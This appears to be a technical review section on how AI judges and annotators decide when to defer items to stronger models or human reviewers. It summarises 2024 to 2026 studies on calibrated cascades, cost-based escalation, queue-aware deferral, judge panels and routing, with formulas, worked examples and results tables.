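It is uncertain whether joint training would be worth the effort. In earlier experiments, its advantage shrank as classifiers grew, which suggests that a large judge would gain little, while a small, cheap one might gain more by concentrating on the items it keeps. Joint training may also make a judge worse at the items it defers. That would be a problem if the team also used the judge to score every answer in a training run, or if the stronger model it defers to were withdrawn or replaced.

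## Deferral tested in AI judges and annotators, 2024 to 2026

An AI judge should hand over an item when the next decision-maker's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the fee. Applying this rule requires information about both the judge and the next decision-maker. Researchers have tested several systems that pass verdicts or labels to a stronger model or a person. These differ mainly in how much information they use about whoever comes next. Some use none or assume the person is always right, while others measure how well the next model does on different kinds of items.

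### A guaranteed rate of agreement

In *Trust or Escalate*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, Jung and colleagues built a cascade of AI judges that compare two answers or two summaries. A cheap judge sees each pair first. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands; otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

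Because the judges' stated probabilities were far too high, the researchers measured confidence with simulated annotators. They showed a judge up to five past choices by one real annotator and asked which answer that person would prefer. They then repeated this with examples from other annotators and averaged the results. If answer A gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in five runs, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70.

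For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers, simulated annotators reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gap fell from 37.4 to 7.5 points. But when the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 11.3 points, so much of the improvement probably came from averaging over several prompts rather than from the annotators' preferences.

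To set a threshold, the operator chooses α, the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The method also needs a calibration set of items with human verdicts, usually 500 in these tests. For a threshold λ, let n be the number of calibration items on which the judge's confidence is at least λ, and d the number of those on which it disagrees with people. The method calculates

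R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P( Binomial(n, R) ≤ d ) ≥ δ.

R⁺(λ) is an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance variation in the calibration set. The method starts with the highest threshold and lowers it while R⁺(λ) stays at or below α.

Suppose α and δ are both 0.10. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 items, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. A group of fewer than 22 items cannot pass even with no disagreements, because the upper limit stays above 10%.

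With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold satisfies

P( judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α.

In a cascade, the method sets each judge's threshold using only the calibration items that earlier judges deferred. It also divides δ by the number of judges, which keeps the total chance of failure at or below δ.

The proof assumes that the calibration items and future items are drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee covers the average over all judged items, so 90% agreement overall could mean 97% on one subject and 70% on another. Agreement means matching the majority when an item has several human labels, or matching one person's label when it has only one, as in the chatbot comparisons.

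Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as the three judges and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how many items each method judged and how often it reached the target.

| Task and target | Method | Items judged (%) | Runs that met the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.90 | 89.6 | 42.0 |
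| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4-turbo, observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| Summaries, 90% | Cascade with guarantee | 55.7 | 90.8 |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4-turbo, observed disagreement below 15% | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Cascade with guarantee | 63.2 | 91.0 |

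A threshold chosen from the observed disagreement rate met the target in only about half of runs, because the true rate was as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. The guaranteed method met the target in about 90% of runs, as it should with δ = 0.10, and judged about as many items.

GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on chatbot answers. But simulating five annotators takes five prompts per judge, so the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4-turbo alone and judged 60.9% of the pairs. For a target of 80%, slightly more than GPT-4-turbo achieved alone, a one-prompt cascade judged 77.6% of the pairs at about a fifth of the cost. All three judges date from 2023, and stronger ones would probably leave fewer pairs undecided.

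The researchers also calibrated the cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met every target in at least 90% of runs, although the proof doesn't cover this change. At a 90% target, it judged only 31.8% of the pairs.

### Why this is rejection

In *Trust or Escalate*, each judge's threshold for deferring depends on its own confidence and record of agreement, not on the next judge's skill. If a coin toss replaced the second judge, the first judge's threshold would stay the same. The guarantee would still hold, because no threshold for the coin toss could pass.

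Each judge therefore has a reject option, with a target error rate in place of Chow's fixed penalty. Suppose the target is 90% accuracy, and a judge is right on 85% of items about code and 85% of those about tone. If its confidence reflects this, it hands both kinds to a stronger judge. If the stronger judge is right on 97% of the code items and 80% of the tone items, accuracy rises on code but falls on tone. A deferral rule would hand over only the code items.

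Keeping the tone items could break the guarantee, because Jung and colleagues' method limits errors only among the verdicts the system gives, whereas learning to defer counts errors on every item.

One person is less likely to match the majority on the comparisons that the cascade leaves to people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgments on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that it declined. Both percentages are somewhat too high because they count each person's own vote toward the majority.

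### Weighing an error against the cost of asking

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make predictions and then decide for themselves whether to act on each one or pass the case to a person. The tasks included predicting whether crowdworkers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic and whether a lender would approve a loan.

The person in this set-up is always right. If an error is penalized R times as heavily as asking, the best policy is Chow's rule: ask when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, or 75% at R = 4. If the person were right only 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.90 − 0.25 = 65%, and a model that used 75% would ask too often.

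To separate a model's willingness to ask a person from its self-confidence, the researchers put an accuracy figure in the prompt, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask a person half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicted that they would ask more than half the time even at perfect accuracy.

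These prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced one model with another could unintentionally send far more or far fewer cases to people.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy when the prompt didn't give an accuracy figure. Their escalation rates implied average estimates of 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimates for particular groups of cases were as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

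The next test set R at 4 and measured how often the model correctly chose between acting and asking.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| States the accuracy | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Also says that an error costs four times as much as asking | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Allows more reasoning, without the cost | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Gives the cost and allows more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on examples with the calculation written out worked best. For instance, if accuracy is 80% and R = 4, acting has an expected cost of 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, less than the cost of 1 for asking, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including a film-preference task absent from its training data.

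All those tests stated the accuracy. When the researchers left it out on two of the tasks, the score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at R = 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to compare costs, but an AI judge also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

### When reviewers have a queue

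Reviewers who are already busy are more expensive to ask. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate that expense from the number of cases waiting. Their system sees a language model's confidence level and the length of the queue, and defers when

accuracy at this confidence level < 1 − M(b)/c_e.

Here c_e is the cost of an error, b is the number of cases in the queue, and M(b) is the cost of adding another case. M(b) includes the reviewer's fee and the expected delay to that case and later ones, so it also depends on how many rounds remain.

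In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Reviewers completed one case in 35% of rounds. With these settings, the formula gives a threshold of 0.69 in the last round if no cases are waiting and 0.35 if four are. An answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to a reviewer if the queue is empty but stands if four cases are waiting.

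The system has information about the reviewers' speed and workload but assumes they are always right. If they were wrong 10% of the time, deferring a case would add 0.10 expected errors. The threshold for an empty queue would fall to 0.59, so the system would keep the same answer even with no queue.

The system starts without an estimate of how often the model is right at each confidence level, and builds one only from completed reviews. At levels with few reviews, it uses a cautiously low estimate, so a few lucky answers don't stop it from requesting more reviews.

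Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions answered by two small Qwen models. The confidence score was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. When all 20 agreed on a medical question, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A system that treated the score as a true probability had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning method, measured against a policy that knew the true accuracies. On the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, the same system was competitive with their main method over 100,000 rounds.

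### Including the next model's average accuracy

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes the stronger model's accuracy in the rule. A weaker model estimates, while it is still writing, whether its finished answer will be right. A simple version of the rule hands the task over when this estimate is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. The last term covers the T − t steps that the weaker model would still have to write, at a cost of κ each. Once the answer is complete, this term is zero and the formula is the Bayes rule for deferral with a constant expert accuracy.

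If q is 0.85 and γ/L is 0.10, the final threshold is 0.75. Replacing the stronger model with one that is right 80% of the time lowers it to 0.70. The threshold in *Trust or Escalate* would not change. But q is the same for every task, so the rule cannot adjust when the stronger model is good at one kind of task and poor at another.

Shaikh also derived a better version that accounts for the value of waiting for more evidence. A first test, on code generation, used a constant threshold with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Shaikh reports that handing over before the weaker model had finished gave better results for the same cost than deciding afterward. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could use the same approach, though the experiment did not include one.

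### Sending items to specialist judges

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, measure how much each judge adds to the judges already in use. Using items whose correct verdicts are known, they estimate how often answer A is actually the better one for each combination of verdicts from the current panel. A new judge's gain is the average squared change in these estimates when its verdict is added.

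Suppose answer A is better in 60% of the cases where the current panel prefers it. A new judge divides these cases into two equal groups, and A is better in 90% of one and 30% of the other. The estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.90 or 0.30, a change of 0.30 either way, so the gain is 0.30², or 0.09. A judge that always repeats an existing verdict has a gain of zero, however accurate it is.

The method adds a judge for all items if the judge's gain on separate validation data, minus any penalty for its cost, exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. It then repeats the search within groups of items that the user has defined, so it can call a specialist for one group only. It stops when no remaining judge offers enough gain. The final verdict combines the answers of all the judges called, whereas a deferral system accepts the answer of one.

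The main tests used seven judges, six of them open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. LLMBar contains pairs of answers, some designed to mislead judges about which one follows the instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Best single judge | All seven judges | Selected judges | Average calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 68.2 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 3.46 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 2.29 |
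| RewardBench (preferences) | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 1.80 |
| Arena100K (preferences) | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 1.00 |

The selected judges achieved the gain on LLMBar at a higher cost than a single judge, but calling all seven and combining them in the same way cost even more and was less accurate. A different way of combining all seven had a lower average squared error than the selected judges, 0.180 compared with 0.188, but needed twice as many calls. On Arena100K, the selection method kept only one judge because none of the others added enough.

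A stricter gain threshold of 0.020 did even better on LLMBar, reaching 74.4% with an average of two calls. Some of the judges that passed the usual threshold had probably fitted chance patterns in the labelled data. The choice of specialists was also unstable, as even the pairings of judge and group listed as typical appeared in only five or six of ten random splits.

The researchers then added four exact copies of one judge. The copies had no gain, so their shared errors did not distort the method's results. Another method, which weights judges by their estimated reliability, counted the repeated verdicts as extra evidence, and its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

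This rule uses more information about the next judge than a confidence threshold does, because it measures each judge's contribution by group and accounts for the earlier judges' verdicts. However, the LLMBar groups come from benchmark labels that show whether a pair is natural or misleading, and in what way. Comparisons from real users lack these labels, so a team would need a classifier to identify the groups, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit. The pool of judges also included no people, so the study does not test when a person should take over.

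### Estimating both models' success on each item

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the online retailer Wayfair, came closer to the gain formula from the previous section. Its system decides whether a photograph meets the 11 rules for a product's main image. The system can have Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answer directly, have it answer after extra reasoning, or send the image to a person.

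A small network estimates three probabilities from the image and the product description: that the direct answer is right (p_d), that the reasoned answer is right (p_r), and that both are wrong. If the last is high, or if both p_d and p_r are low, the image goes to a person. Otherwise, the system pays for reasoning only when

p_r − p_d > λ · (extra cost of reasoning),

where training adjusts λ to keep spending within a budget. This rule estimates the next model's skill on each item, but it treats people as always right.

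The researchers trained the network on 6,550 labelled images and tested it on 1,405. The table shows how both kinds of answer would have done on the images assigned to each route.

| Route | Share of images (%) | Direct answer right (%) | Reasoned answer right (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.6 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 12.8 |
| Reasoning | 37.7 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 12.5 |
| Person | 21.7 | 39.7 | 33.8 | 50.8 |

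Reasoning helped most on the images that the router sent to the reasoning model. On the images sent to people, reasoning was less accurate than a direct answer, so a cascade that sent every difficult image to the reasoning model would have made more errors on those images.

The complete system reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for direct answers alone and 69.3% for reasoning alone. Most of the improvement depends on counting every human answer as correct. If people were right on 90% of the images they received, accuracy would be 80.7%. If they were right on 70%, which is conceivable for borderline images, it would be 76.3%.

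A simpler router that used the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% accuracy while sending 20.0% of images to people. On the images the models answered, accuracy was almost the same, at 78.0% with the new router and 77.5% with the simpler one. The small overall difference therefore came partly from sending more images to people.

The new router's clearer advantage was in token use. It saved 66.2% of the reasoning tokens compared with always reasoning, while the simpler router saved 55.2%. These figures understate the gap, because the simpler router needs the reasoning model's confidence before it can choose, but Lyu and colleagues counted its reasoning tokens only for the images where it used the reasoned answer.

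### Human reviews as training data

Lyu and colleagues also treat each human review as a new label. Reviewers' answers could help retrain the router, improve the prompts or show that a business rule is unclear. On the rule that the product must be the main focus, the two ways of using Gemini were both wrong on 17.4% of images. On objective rules, such as whether a person appears in the picture, they were never both wrong.

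The experiment did not test this feedback loop, because all the training labels came from a review before launch. Labels from referred images alone would also exclude the router's confident mistakes, unless people checked a random sample of the other images.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases deferral on the value of human labels for training reward models, which learn from preference labels to score answers. The researchers collected about 10,000 comparisons with labels from both people and a language model, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to train another model to predict how well a reward model would perform if people labelled a given set of comparisons and the language model labelled the rest.

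The router chooses the mixture of human and language-model labels with the best predicted performance. These mixtures produced better reward models than labels from either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. The router therefore takes into account which human labels improve the reward model, but it doesn't estimate whether a person would be right on a particular comparison. A correct human label adds little if the language model would have given the same one.

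### The missing test of a consistent loss

No published study appears to have trained an AI judge with a consistent deferral loss. Lyu and colleagues trained their router partly on the expected error of its choices, but they kept both models fixed and did not estimate human accuracy.

A direct test would use an open-weight judge and the kind of data described in the previous section to compare four methods. The first defers when the judge's confidence falls below a threshold. The second uses a rule trained to predict the difference between the expert and a fixed judge. The other two use a consistent loss, either to add a deferral output to the fixed judge or to train the judge and the deferral rule together. All four should defer the same share of items, so that none gains an advantage by deferring more often.

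The learned rules should beat the threshold only if the expert's advantage varies in ways that the judge's confidence doesn't reflect. To check this, researchers could replace an expert who is strong on code but weak on tone with one who has the opposite strengths, and retrain each system. The learned rules should then defer different items, while the threshold system would still rank items in the same order.

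If, on 5% of items, only one of two rules leads to the right final verdict, the test set would need about 1,900 items to measure the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.
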